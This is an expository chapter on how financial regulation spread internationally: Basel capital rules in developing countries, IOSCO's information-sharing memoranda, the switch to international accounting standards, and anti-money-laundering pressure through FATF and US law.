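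Adoption was much slower than planned. In May 2018, Hohl and colleagues surveyed 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee. They found that 30 still used the 1988 rules, 10 used Basel II, and 60 had the main elements of Basel III in place.

| Region | On Basel III | On Basel II | Still on Basel I | All surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Middle East | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Asia | 8 | 3 | 7 | 18 |
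| Africa | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Americas | 6 | 1 | 16 | 23 |

Half of the Basel III adopters were European, and most of those were following EU law. Several of the Middle Eastern adopters are financial centres that compete for foreign business. Elsewhere, 20 of 56 jurisdictions had adopted Basel III, and half still used Basel I.

Richer countries were also more likely to have adopted the newer Basel rules. The World Bank's *Standards in Finance* uses a 2016 survey of 134 countries, all of which had one of the Basel regimes. Basel III was in force in 84% of high-income countries, about a third of lower-middle-income countries and no low-income country. Almost two-thirds of low-income countries were still on Basel I.

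A jurisdiction had to adopt only the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and two of the Basel II methods for measuring risk to count as a Basel III country in the 2018 survey. Of the 100 jurisdictions surveyed, 97 had modified the capital rules. Some changes made the rules stricter, and 18 of the 60 Basel III countries set minimum ratios above the Committee's.

Other choices are more worrying. Forty of the 60 let banks use their own models for at least one kind of risk, and ten of those forty had neither of the safeguards the Committee had designed against models that make a bank look too safe. These safeguards are a floor under the models' results and a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. Of the remaining thirty, 24 were European countries that had the floor, and the other six had the leverage ratio.

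### Why poorer countries adopted all, part or none

In 2009, after the global financial crisis, the Committee admitted regulators from the large emerging economies, including Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Indonesia and Korea, which had promised the IMF eleven years earlier that they would adopt Basel ratios, also joined, but Thailand did not. Jones (2020), in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries*, notes that only two of the world's 84 low- and lower-middle-income countries, India and Indonesia, have a seat on the Committee, and that regulators from rich countries still dominate its discussions.

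Jones led a four-year project with fourteen contributing authors on why countries that did not write the Basel rules adopt them. They interviewed more than 200 regulators, bank employees and other experts, and studied ten countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share one set of bank rules. Of the places studied, only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had any part of Basel II or III in force when the project began in 2015. By January 2019, all but Ethiopia did. The table combines the project's adoption scores with explanations from *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, a draft of the introduction to the project's book (Jones 2020).

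| Case | Parts of Basel II and III adopted, out of 18 | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 14 | Politicians, then supervisors, then banks expanding abroad |
| Rwanda | 10 | A plan to make Kigali a financial centre |
| West African union | 10 | Its central bank, with IMF encouragement |
| Ghana | 8 | One party's plan for a regional financial centre |
| Tanzania | 8 | A new central bank governor with international ties |
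| Kenya | 7 | An independent central bank |
| Nigeria | 6 | Supervisors, who enforced slowly |
| Angola | 5 | Banks' need to keep their links abroad; little enforcement |
| Bolivia | 5 | Supervisors, while the government kept steering credit |
| Vietnam | 3 | Reformers in the ruling party; little enforcement |
| Ethiopia | 0 | A government policy of staying apart |

The scores count regulations that a country has issued, so a high one is no proof that its supervisors enforce them.

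Countries rarely adopted the Basel rules mainly because they worried about bank failures. Politicians adopted the newest standard to advertise their countries to foreign investors. Three days after sanctions on Iran were lifted in January 2016, its central bank governor promised to implement the latest Basel standards. Large local banks wanted to reassure supervisors in countries where they hoped to open branches, and central bankers met colleagues abroad who already used the rules. IMF and World Bank staff sometimes pressed for adoption and sometimes advised against it. The IMF's encouragement strongly influenced the West African union's central bank, which had little to fear from national politicians.

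Ghana is the clearest case of adoption as a political choice. The New Patriotic Party, which has close ties to international finance, moved towards Basel whenever it was in office. The National Democratic Congress preferred to direct credit to industry and support Ghanaian banks, and adoption stalled when it governed. After returning to power in 2017, the New Patriotic Party government implemented major parts of Basel II and III.

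The reasons to hold back were also mostly political. The Basel rules assume that banks decide for themselves whom to lend to. That does not suit governments that steer credit to favoured industries or politicians who steer it to friends. Some supervisors doubted that such complex rules made sense for their banks, and small domestic banks objected to the cost. Jones had expected foreign banks to lobby for Basel to gain an edge over local ones, but they mostly adapted to local conditions and took the same view as the domestic banks.

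Mock compliance also appeared where countries faced strong pressures both for and against the Basel rules. Angola's banks had long made loans to political insiders, often without collateral. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and the fall in oil prices from 2014, Angola came to need the confidence of foreign banks. It issued Basel-style rules but left insider lending largely unchanged. Nigeria's supervisors themselves favoured Basel II but moved slowly, because strict enforcement would have forced them to intervene in several weak banks.

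### Whether the rules suited the countries that adopted them

Copying makes the most sense for a supervisor with few staff. Writing bank rules from scratch is expensive, and a country that adopts a known standard gets rules that foreign banks, investors and supervisors already understand. The 1988 Accord served this purpose fairly well. Jones reports wide agreement that the Accord, together with the Core Principles, is useful in poorer countries.

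Basel II and III are much harder to defend in these countries. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that a clerk could have worked out a bank's requirement under Basel I "on the back of a small envelope", while a large bank under Basel II might need over 200 million calculations. The problem for poorer countries is usually this complexity, since their banks mostly take deposits and make ordinary loans. The required ratios are seldom too high for them, because many already demanded more capital than the Committee did. According to Hohl and colleagues, the Committee's members mostly apply the full rules only to banks with more than €20–30 billion in assets, a size that few banks in low-income countries approach.

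Other critics object to particular risk weights. *Global banking rules are failing emerging markets* (Songwe, Frazer and Henry, 2025) argues that developing countries need investment in infrastructure, technology, health and education. It calls for lower capital requirements on infrastructure loans where the record of defaults justifies them, and for strong regional lenders such as the Africa Finance Corporation to receive the zero risk weight that some global development banks already have. Countries outside the OECD could have made a similar complaint about the 1988 weights.

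In principle, countries outside the Committee are free to adapt the Basel rules. In 2011 the IMF, the World Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the international standard-setters, advised poorer countries to put the Core Principles in place first and move to the newer capital rules at their own pace. According to the BIS, the Committee and its consultative group for non-members made clear in November 2019 that only members' internationally active banks must follow the framework in full. But supervisors who simplify the rules also have to convince foreigners that they are still rigorous, and Hohl and colleagues found that many supervisors wanted international guidance on how much they could simplify.

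Jones's evidence suggests that countries can adapt the Basel standards more than they think, because they seem to gain about as much reputation from adopting part of Basel II and III as from adopting all of it. The Philippines, for example, changed the risk weights on loans to small and medium-sized firms to avoid discouraging banks from making them. But working out such changes takes skilled staff, and the job now falls to the supervisors who have the fewest. Jones would prefer the Committee to build simpler versions into the standards when it drafts them.

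## 1986 to the present: securities regulators, IOSCO and accounting rules

Securities regulators never produced a counterpart to the Basel Accord. They built a system through IOSCO for sharing evidence, which now covers most countries with a stock market. Between 1988 and 1992 they tried to agree on how much capital securities firms should hold, but failed. Most of the world chose international accounting standards over American ones, and in 2007 the SEC accepted those standards from foreign companies. American markets were the largest throughout, so market size alone cannot explain these different results.

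### The SEC's bilateral memoranda

A trader with inside information about a New York company can place an order through a bank in Zurich, in the name of a company registered in Panama. The SEC can see the trade, but the trader's name is in the bank's files, and Swiss law may forbid the bank to reveal it.

The Swiss regulator may have reasons not to help. Simmons notes that regulators are cautious about sharing sensitive information because their own firms press them to keep it confidential. A request for evidence against a citizen who traded from a screen at home can also look like an attempt to apply American law abroad.

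In 1986 the SEC began to sign memoranda of understanding with individual foreign regulators, setting out what information each side intends to give the other and on what conditions. Typically, each regulator promises to pass on anything that may point to a breach of the other's laws. A few memoranda go further, such as the SEC's May 1995 agreement with a British fund regulator, which allowed each to inspect fund managers in the other's country. The memoranda are not legally binding, so a regulator that breaks one mainly risks losing the other side's help.

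By the end of 1997, American regulators had more than ninety such agreements on record with IOSCO. The British had 45, the French 28, the Spanish 17, the Italians 14 and the Japanese four. Forty-nine countries had at least one, and 21 of them had signed their first with the United States. A former SEC lawyer recalls in the World Federation of Exchanges' *Political interference threatens advances in cross-border market regulation* that the agency's two main aims abroad in those years were to persuade foreign companies to list in the United States and to build relationships with foreign regulators, often through memoranda.

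Simmons had predicted little harmonisation here. In her account, other countries readily follow the dominant centre when they have an incentive to emulate, meaning that they or their firms gain by copying its rule. A bank that met the Basel ratio could borrow more easily, but no firm gained customers because its regulator had promised to hand over its trading records. Unpunished fraud abroad did not threaten the American financial system as a weak foreign bank might, either. Simmons concedes that information sharing is the case her theory explains worst, and thinks she underestimated how much the SEC lost when foreign regulators would not help it prosecute fraud.

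Reciprocity probably explains much of the rest. A French regulator that wants US records next year has a reason to answer a US request this year, and the two regulators can settle the terms without a conference. Silvers (2025), in *Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets*, reports that memoranda of understanding improve cross-border enforcement across a wide range of cases and countries without requiring the partners' rules to converge.

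Bilateral deals were less useful when the danger lay in a firm's total position. In 1995 Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed after a trader in Singapore ran up huge losses on Japanese share contracts. The Singapore and Osaka exchanges each held part of the information that would have exposed the danger, but no regulator could readily see all of it. In March 1996, 49 exchanges and clearing houses and 14 regulators agreed informally to share information about members' positions. Japanese law kept Japan's authorities from signing, and the Italian exchanges could not sign because they were not legally allowed to monitor their members.

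### How the multilateral memorandum works

If 129 regulators each wanted a bilateral agreement with every other, they would need 8,256 agreements. In 2002 IOSCO's members instead adopted a single text, the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding, under which any signatory can ask any other for help. The memorandum does not create legal obligations or override domestic law, and it leaves existing bilateral memoranda in place.

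A regulator cannot join simply by signing. It first has to show that its country's law gives it the powers to deliver what it promises. According to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the applicant answers nine questions and attaches the laws that support each answer. Its powers must let it:

- obtain the records needed to reconstruct any trade in securities or derivatives, including those of the bank and brokerage accounts involved
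- find out which people own or control the company behind a trade
- take statements from people who may know something relevant, at least when they are willing
- pass the results to a foreign regulator and keep foreign requests confidential.

A regulator can qualify with indirect powers, for example if another government body can obtain bank records for it. It must also explain the penalties for refusing to hand over information and whether secrecy laws could interfere. Another question is whether the regulator can help when nobody has broken its own country's law, an issue IOSCO calls independent interest. Without that power, a country that did not ban some form of market abuse could decline every request about it.

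One of seven verification teams, made up of enforcement specialists from member regulators, checks the answers against the laws and often asks the applicant follow-up questions. The team reports to a screening group, which makes a recommendation to three senior IOSCO chairs, who decide. An applicant can comment on the draft report, argue its case before the screening group and ask IOSCO's board to review the decision. Members with a conflict of interest do not take part. The process usually takes several months.

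A regulator that passes the screening goes on a public list called Appendix A. One that fails because its law is too weak can join a second list, Appendix B, by promising in writing to seek the missing powers. The screening identifies the provisions that stand in the way, so the regulator can take a specific request to its finance ministry or parliament, backed by an international body's judgement. Each country decides how to change its law. A-Team Insight's *Six Further Jurisdictions to Join IOSCO's Fight* reports that South Korea and Uruguay moved from Appendix B to full membership in 2010, after the review had found that they needed changes.

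IOSCO's members read each other's statutes before admitting anyone. The Basel system of the 1990s had no similar procedure. The Basel Committee published a rule and left countries to report whether they followed it.

### Pressure on those that had not signed

The multilateral memorandum had eight signatories in its first year. By September 2013, 97 of the 125 eligible members had signed. That month IOSCO introduced penalties (DerivSource, 2013) for the other 28, whose names it had already published in February. They could no longer nominate candidates for leadership posts, and those already in such posts would have to step down by the end of March 2014. The non-signatories would then lose their places on policy committees in June and their votes in September.

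The same resolution suggested that members take precautions when dealing with firms linked to countries that had not signed the memorandum. This may matter more to a small country than its vote at IOSCO, because its banks and investors could be shut out of foreign markets. Some members already took such precautions. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) expected overseas companies seeking a listing to come from places with reasonable arrangements for cooperation. India let foreign investors buy its shares and mutual funds only if they lived in a country that had signed the memorandum or had a bilateral agreement with India's regulator. Each of these is a market access condition, a requirement that foreign firms must meet to do business in a country's market. Such conditions gave countries the incentive to emulate that the bilateral memoranda had lacked.

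Under its agreement with the European Union, Andorra had to sign the memorandum before it could formally adopt the euro, and it signed in 2013. IOSCO now requires a signature for full membership.

IOSCO (2022) counted 129 signatories. The figure was 131 in February 2026, according to IOSCO's 2026 work plan, and Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reports that Belize's regulator had joined by May. Signatories made 56 requests for information in 2003, 520 in 2006, 2,374 in 2012 and 5,532 in 2021. These figures show that regulators find the system worth using, but not how many requests got a full answer.

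Mock compliance is harder under the memorandum than with capital ratios. A regulator that asks for a bank record knows whether it has arrived, whereas a foreign investor cannot tell whether a supervisor is letting a bank hide its bad loans. All signatories sit on the group that monitors the memorandum, and any of them can report another that has become unwilling or unable to help. As a last resort, the three chairs can expel that signatory. However, the memorandum requires only the kinds of help listed in its text. China's regulator signed in 2007, but for years afterwards American inspectors could not examine the work of auditors in China.

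In March 2017 IOSCO approved an enhanced version of the memorandum. It lets regulators obtain audit working papers and telephone and internet records, compel people to attend interviews, and advise each other on freezing assets, according to the SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. IOSCO wants every signatory to move to this version eventually, but few have. Kenya, Malaysia and Spain signed in May 2025, bringing the total to 30, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The enhanced version was then eight years old, and the original had more than 60 signatories at that age. Many parliaments are slow to give securities regulators the power to compel testimony or read phone records, because such powers raise civil liberties questions.

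Regulators still make bilateral agreements. On 20 October 2026 the SEC announced a framework with France's Autorité des Marchés Financiers for sharing information about cross-border investment firms. EconoTimes' *SEC and French AMF agree framework for cross-border fund supervision* (2026) reports that the arrangement makes it easier for French asset managers to register in the United States, and that the SEC will process new and pending applications under it. Unlike the multilateral memorandum, which is a tool for investigating suspected offences, the French agreement concerns routine supervision. It gives the SEC the means to supervise French firms as they gain easier access to American clients.

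### The failed talks on capital for securities firms

In 1988, the year of the Basel Accord, IOSCO's members began talks on a similar capital minimum for securities firms. The idea seemed natural because banks in Germany and much of continental Europe traded shares and bonds, competing with specialised firms in New York, London and Tokyo, and the Basel rules then covered only the risk that borrowers would not repay.

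Securities firms need capital for a different reason than banks do. A bank's loans are hard to sell, so it needs enough capital to survive while it waits for repayment. A securities firm mostly owns things it can sell within days, and the SEC wanted a failing firm to be able to close, sell its assets and pay all its customers. The SEC's net capital rule therefore starts with the firm's capital and subtracts whatever the firm cannot quickly turn into cash, such as its offices. It then subtracts a percentage of the market value of the firm's investments, known as a haircut, in case prices fall before the firm can sell. The haircut on ordinary shares was 15%. The remaining capital must exceed a minimum, which for large firms is usually 2% of an amount close to what their customers owe them. For example, a firm with $30 million of capital, $5 million of it tied up in offices, and $100 million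 of shares would have $10 million left after the deductions. If its customers owed it $400 million, it would need about $8 million, so it would pass.

European regulators preferred to split the risk of a share portfolio in two. One charge covered the risk that a particular company would do badly, and the other the risk that the whole market would fall. The European Community wrote this into its Capital Adequacy Directive in 1993. A firm needed capital of 4% of all its share positions added together, or 2% if they were liquid and well spread, plus 8% of the difference between the shares it owned and those it had sold short. (A firm sells short by selling borrowed shares, and gains if the price falls.)

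For a firm that only owned shares worth 100, the European charge was at most 12, against the SEC's 15. The gap was much wider for a firm that owned shares worth 100 and had sold short other shares worth 100. Its European charge was at most 8, because in a general market fall it would lose about as much on the shares it owned as it gained on those it had sold short. The SEC gave little credit for this offset and would have deducted more than 25.

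Britain wanted an agreement on capital rules. It had opened up the City of London in 1986 and regulated securities firms under a new system whose capital rules gave credit for spreading and offsetting risks. London's firms were also about to compete with continental banks in the European single market. Countries whose banks traded securities wanted banks and securities firms to be treated equally when they held the same shares. The Basel Committee joined the talks because the banks its members supervised were trading more, and in January 1992 the Committee and IOSCO seemed close to a common approach.

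The SEC's chairman, Richard Breeden, then opposed it, objecting that the proposed minimum was too low, and the talks ended that autumn without agreement. The SEC could still have demanded more than the minimum, as many countries do under the Basel rules. But American firms could then have asked why they had to hold twice as much as a figure the SEC itself had endorsed, and the SEC would have gained very little in return.

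The Basel negotiators had put the items they disputed into a second tier of capital and still announced a single figure of 8%. The securities regulators could not make a similar compromise because they disagreed about how to measure risk.

### Singer's theory, and how well it fits

In *Capital Rules*, Singer (2004) asks why some regulators campaign for international standards while others resist them. He treats a regulator as an agent who answers to a legislature. Legislators want firms to be both safe and competitive, and if firms fall badly short on either, they may hold hearings, rewrite the law or take away the regulator's powers. Most of the time the regulator can choose a level of strictness that satisfies legislators on both counts.

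On Singer's theory, regulators seek a common rule when they have to tighten at home and their firms would lose business to foreign rivals if they tightened alone. Suppose foreign banks hold 4% capital. The public is content if domestic banks hold at least 5%, and domestic banks can hold up to 6% before they lose so much business that legislators object. The regulator can then choose anything from 5% to 6%. If a run of bank failures makes the public want at least 7%, no figure satisfies both the public and legislators. The regulator can satisfy both only by getting foreign banks to hold more too, so that domestic banks can hold 7% without losing business.

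| Regulator | Had to tighten at home? | Would firms lose to rivals? | Sought a common rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank agencies, 1984–88 | Yes, Congress had ordered minimum capital levels | Yes, to Japanese banks | Yes |
| SEC, 1988–92 | Little pressure | Little threat | No |
| UK securities regulators, 1988–92 | Yes, under the new system | Yes, to continental banks | Yes |

The American bank agencies fit the theory best, since they went looking for partners abroad only after Congress had made them tighten.

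The SEC's case takes more interpretation. Share prices in New York fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, and Drexel Burnham Lambert, one of Wall Street's largest firms, collapsed in 1990. The securities chapter of Singer's later book, *Regulating capital*, is subtitled "financial instability and regulatory divergence", so he does not treat this as a calm period. But the SEC could say that its rule had worked, because Drexel's customers got their money when its brokerage closed. American securities firms also led the world, so the SEC could have tightened its rule alone without driving much business abroad. Without a competitive threat, it did not need foreign help to respond to the instability.

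This reasoning may be too convenient. Someone who knew only about the crash and Drexel might well have predicted in 1990 that the SEC would want an international rule. The pressure a regulator feels is hard to measure except by what it does next, and there are only two cases. Singer's book adds a third, insurance, where he partly attributes the lack of a common standard to fragmented domestic supervision. In the United States, each state regulates insurers itself.

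The theory also predicts who will ask for a common rule, but not who will get one. Britain wanted an agreement in both negotiations. In 1987 it had the United States on its side, and together they could make Japan and France fear exclusion from New York and London. In 1992 it faced the United States alone and had nothing to threaten it with. Britain did get a common rule with its European neighbours, in talks that ran alongside IOSCO's. Kurz (2004) compares the two sets of talks in *Harmonising international capital adequacy standards for securities firms*. European governments could pass a binding directive by majority vote and had set themselves a deadline for the single market, while IOSCO had neither binding votes nor a deadline.

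The Basel Committee went on without the securities regulators and in 1996 issued a market risk rule for banks only. American securities firms stayed under the SEC's rule, so the same portfolio could require different amounts of capital depending on whether a bank or a securities firm held it.

### Daimler-Benz and the price of a New York listing

The SEC had even more leverage over company accounts. A foreign company that wanted to list its shares in New York could keep its accounts under its home country's rules, but it had to reconcile them to US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). This meant publishing a statement showing, item by item, what its profit and net worth would have been under US GAAP.

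In 1993 Daimler-Benz, the car maker, became the first German company to list in New York. That year it made a profit of DM615 million under German accounting rules but a loss of DM1.8 billion under American ones, which Simmons says stunned potential investors.

German and American rules could produce different profits for the same company without any fraud. Accounting in much of continental Europe grew out of tax returns and the needs of banks that made long-term loans, while American and British accounting served shareholders who wanted to know how the company was currently doing. German rules let a company set money aside in good years for loosely defined future costs and bring it back in bad ones. A company that earned 200 in one year and lost 50 in the next would report those figures under American rules. Under German rules, it could set aside 80 in the first year and report 120, then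 release the 80 in the second and report a profit of 30. Both methods give a total of 150 over the two years, but only the American one shows the loss in the second year.

A 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued that the cost of complying with American law, which could mean keeping two sets of accounts, kept the vast majority of foreign issuers out of American public markets. London let a large international bond market for professional investors regulate itself. But compliance costs deterred fewer companies as the rewards of an American listing grew. The number of foreign companies on the New York Stock Exchange quadrupled between 1992 and 2000, to 400.

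Some companies went beyond what the SEC asked and adopted US GAAP outright, as Veba, then Germany's fourth-largest company, did in 1996. Even Easdaq, a European share market set up on the European Commission's initiative, chose US GAAP. The SEC did not have to lobby any government, since it lost little if German companies kept confusing accounts at home, and those that wanted to raise money in the US came to it.

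The International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), a London-based body of professional accountants, offered an alternative. Its standards had little credibility unless the SEC accepted them, and those it accepted were close to American practice. Simmons concluded in 2001 that the IASC mostly gave American rules a multilateral appearance, and that market power was moving everyone towards the American approach.

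### Why the SEC accepted international standards

That forecast proved wrong within a year or so. In 2002 the European Union passed a regulation requiring its listed companies to use international standards in their group accounts from 2005. The IASC had by then become the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose rules are called International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). About 7,000 companies had to switch. More than 140 countries and territories now require IFRS for most listed companies, while US GAAP remains largely an American standard.

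The EU had been moving in this direction since the mid-1990s. It had given up on a European accounting board, which Britain opposed, and tried to influence the IASC instead. Simmons saw this as politically easier than adopting American rules. It also gave European governments a say in the rules, which they would never have had with US GAAP.

The EU's choice changed the SEC's position in two ways. A company like Daimler-Benz had faced the SEC on its own in 1993, but now every large European company used one set of rules that its government had chosen. The EU could also refuse to recognise US GAAP. Its directives of 2003 and 2004 required foreign companies with securities on European markets to use international standards or rules the EU judged equivalent, so without that recognition American companies would have to reconcile their accounts for Europe, just as Daimler-Benz had done for New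 York.

The American and international accounting boards had agreed in 2002 to bring their standards closer together, so the SEC was being asked to accept smaller differences than it would have been ten years earlier. In November 2007 it dropped the reconciliation requirement for foreign companies that used IFRS as issued by the IASB, but not for those that used a version altered by a government. The EU recognised US GAAP as equivalent from 2009.

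The SEC's stated purpose, according to To Vima's *SEC Signals Possible End to IFRS Reporting Break for Foreign Firms*, was to lower foreign companies' costs and attract more listings. Competition for listings had sharpened because many foreign companies disliked the stricter American audit law of 2002 and London was courting them. But costs cannot be the whole explanation, since critics had made the same complaint in 1991 and the SEC had held firm for sixteen years. By 2007, the European Union's 27 countries had a common accounting standard close enough to the American one to be acceptable, and a market that American companies needed.

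The SEC also gave up little by making this concession. American companies still have to use US GAAP, and a foreign company's use of IFRS does not endanger American banks or brokers. Agreement in the capital talks, by contrast, would have reduced the SEC's power over the firms it regulates.

The SEC's 2007 decision was also conditional. The agency said at the time that the IASB's governance, independence as a standard-setter and ability to obtain stable funding had been significant considerations, according to a legal note on Mondaq. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, created a second board to write standards on sustainability reporting, including climate. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair and a commissioner at the time of the 2007 decision, told an OECD meeting in Paris on 10 September 2025 that the new board risked taking money and attention from accounting. He said that if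 the IASB did not get "full, stable funding", the SEC might need a "retrospective review" of the 2007 decision (Thomson Reuters, *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies’ Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*).

Hundreds of companies, mostly from Europe, Canada and Asia, rely on the 2007 rule. The law firm Linklaters notes that the warning came days after the SEC finished taking comments on whether to regulate foreign companies listed in the United States more tightly. Yet in December 2025 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, called for the American and international boards to resume bringing their rules together, according to the New York accountants' society NYSSCPA. The SEC can still restore the old requirement by changing its own rule, without the consent of the IASB or any foreign government.

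## 1986 to the present: US pressure and US law applied abroad

Foreign companies accepted American accounting rules because they wanted American investors. Banks abroad had no such reason to copy American rules on money laundering (disguising criminal profits as lawful income). In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated money laundering as a crime. Although a bank can borrow more easily if it publishes a good capital ratio, it loses depositors if it reports them to the police. Swiss officials acknowledged that bank secrecy served the country's economic interests. Bankers in Liechtenstein complained that even a mild duty to report suspicious business threatened their ability to compete.

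Strict rules in a large market can also make lax rules elsewhere more profitable. If New York banks start asking where cash came from, some of it moves to places where banks do not ask, and the fewer such places remain, the better the terms their banks can demand. Lax rules abroad also harm the United States, because drug dealers who can hide their profits have more reason to sell drugs there. Simmons cites estimates that up to $100 billion of drug money passed through the American financial system each year. She concludes that rules in a field like this converge only when the dominant financial centre applies political pressure.

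### The Kerry Amendment and its successors

In 1988 Congress passed the Kerry Amendment, which backed the Treasury's talks on cash reporting with the power to shut foreign banks out of the US clearing system. A large international bank could hardly survive losing that access.

No president carried out the threat, and the talks produced little. The Treasury, which had to conduct them, opposed the amendment. Officials feared that foreign banks would build ways of clearing dollars outside the United States, or that foreign governments would retaliate against American banks. Launderers could also move their money from an excluded bank to another. The penalty was severe enough to hurt other banks, because a large bank suddenly cut off from dollar clearing could not pay what it owed them in New York, as had happened when Herstatt failed in 1974.

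Congress later passed narrower versions that proved easier to use. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury forbid American banks to hold accounts for a particular foreign bank. In February 2018 the Treasury proposed this for ABLV, then one of Latvia's largest banks, which it accused of laundering money. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the European Central Bank declared that ABLV was failing, before any ban had taken effect.

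Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, the United States withholds a 30% tax from certain US payments to any foreign financial institution that does not report its American customers' accounts. More than a hundred governments, including Switzerland's, have signed agreements that help their banks comply. Both laws let the United States punish one institution while dollar payments to the rest of its country continue, which makes the threat believable.

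### FATF's reviews and lists

After the Kerry Amendment failed, Washington turned to a multilateral body. In July 1989 the leaders of the Group of Seven large industrial countries, meeting in Paris, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). In 1990 it issued forty nonbinding recommendations, which call on governments to make laundering drug profits a crime, give courts effective powers to seize the money, and ban anonymous accounts. Few countries went as far as the United States, where banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. Most banks abroad lobbied hard against that practice.

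Officials from several countries examine each FATF member's laws and enforcement, and the full membership then debates their report. The mildest sanction is a letter from FATF's president listing the shortcomings, and the harshest is expulsion. For several years, Turkey was the only member that had not made money laundering a crime, and it changed its laws after FATF sanctioned it.

FATF also pressured countries that had never joined. A Seychelles law of the mid-1990s offered anonymity and immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved investments. In 1996 FATF's president publicly called it "an incitement to criminals throughout the world", and FATF urged banks to be wary of business with the islands. The Seychelles eventually repealed the law. In 2000 FATF published a list of fifteen uncooperative jurisdictions: nine island states and territories, Israel,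 Lebanon, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. By October 2006 it had removed every name from the list, including those added in 2001.

FATF now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed with FATF on a plan to fix specific weaknesses by set dates, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). They report on their progress, and FATF sends a team to check before it removes them. The "black list" contains countries against which FATF asks others to act. On 30 October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Burma on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea but only closer checks on business with Burma.

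Regional bodies carry out similar reviews, which extends the system to more than 200 jurisdictions. In June 2026 the FATF (2026) adopted reports on Canada and Turkey in a new round of reviews. Since 2013 its reviewers have graded whether a country's laws work in practice as well as whether they exist. This makes mock compliance harder, because a government has to show investigations, convictions and seized money.

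FATF has been easier on powerful countries. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, because many states let people set up a company without naming its owner. The United States never went on the grey list, because it scored well on most other points and a listing depends on the overall result. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put it on either list despite Ukraine's requests.

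### What a listing costs

A FATF grey listing hurts a country through the way foreign banks respond, since FATF cannot fine anyone and the listing does not prohibit any transaction. A bank in a poorer country usually makes dollar payments through an account at a large foreign bank, often in New York. Suppose the New York bank earns $50,000 a year from such an account and spends $20,000 checking the payments. If a listing raises the cost of the checks to $60,000, the New York bank loses money on the account and has a reason to close it. The US Treasury encourages the extra checks. In October 2026 its financial crimes unit told American institutions that they should consider FATF's view of a country when they review their own procedures.

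*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimated the effect of grey listing on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. A grey listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of gross domestic product (GDP), which would be $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. Direct investment, portfolio investment (such as purchases of shares and bonds) and other flows, mainly bank loans, each fell by about 3% of GDP or a little more.

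Listed countries differ from others in ways that also put off investors, such as weak courts or political unrest, so a simple comparison would attribute the effects of those differences to the list. Economists normally adjust for them, but with dozens of candidate variables and only 89 countries, the result can depend on which variables they choose. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine learning technique that penalises each additional variable and so drops those that add little. They used it to select the variables that help to predict either capital flows or grey listing, then held those constant to estimate the effect of listing.

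This takes much of the choice away from the researcher, but the technique can adjust only for things that somebody has measured. If a corruption scandal frightens investors and also draws FATF's attention, the estimated effect of the listing will include some of the damage from the scandal. A figure as large as 7.6% is therefore better evidence that listing hurts than of how much it hurts.

The change on the day of the listing could also understate the total cost. Verastegui Lira (2026) points out in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, that banks and companies may adjust while FATF is still evaluating a country.

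Countries that depend on foreign banks mostly do what FATF asks, though not always quickly. In October 2026, FATF kept Vietnam on the grey list and put it on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). The black list has done much less to change how Iran and North Korea behave. American sanctions had already cut both off from most international banking, so FATF had little left to threaten them with.

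### BCCI and permission to open in New York

A country can also refuse to let a foreign bank open an office. In 1987, the prospect of Japanese banks being judged in New York and London by an Anglo-American formula helped bring Japan into the Basel talks. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991, Congress made supervision by a foreign bank's home country a formal condition of entry to the US.

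Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, its managers worked in London, and it had offices in about seventy countries. The Luxembourg supervisor was formally responsible for the group, which did nearly all its business elsewhere, and no supervisor saw the whole group. For most of the bank's history, different accounting firms audited the Luxembourg and Cayman banks.

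A group built like this can hide losses by moving them between its banks. Suppose its Luxembourg bank has made a loan of 100 that will never be repaid. It can sell the loan to the Cayman bank for 100 shortly before the Luxembourg inspectors arrive, and buy it back before the Cayman inspectors arrive. Both sets of inspectors find a healthy bank, even though the group has lost 100.

BCCI secretly gained control of First American, a large Washington banking group, through investors who had assured the Federal Reserve that BCCI would not control it. In 1990 BCCI pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money. On 5 July 1991 supervisors in several countries closed most of its operations, leaving depositors and other creditors with claims of around $10 billion.

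Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act that December. Until then a foreign bank needed only a licence from a state government or the OCC to open a branch. Under the Act it also needs the Federal Reserve's approval. The Federal Reserve could approve a branch only if the bank's home authorities supervised it comprehensively on a consolidated basis, that is, examined the whole group, including its foreign subsidiaries. The Federal Reserve could also close state-licensed offices of banks that lacked such supervision.

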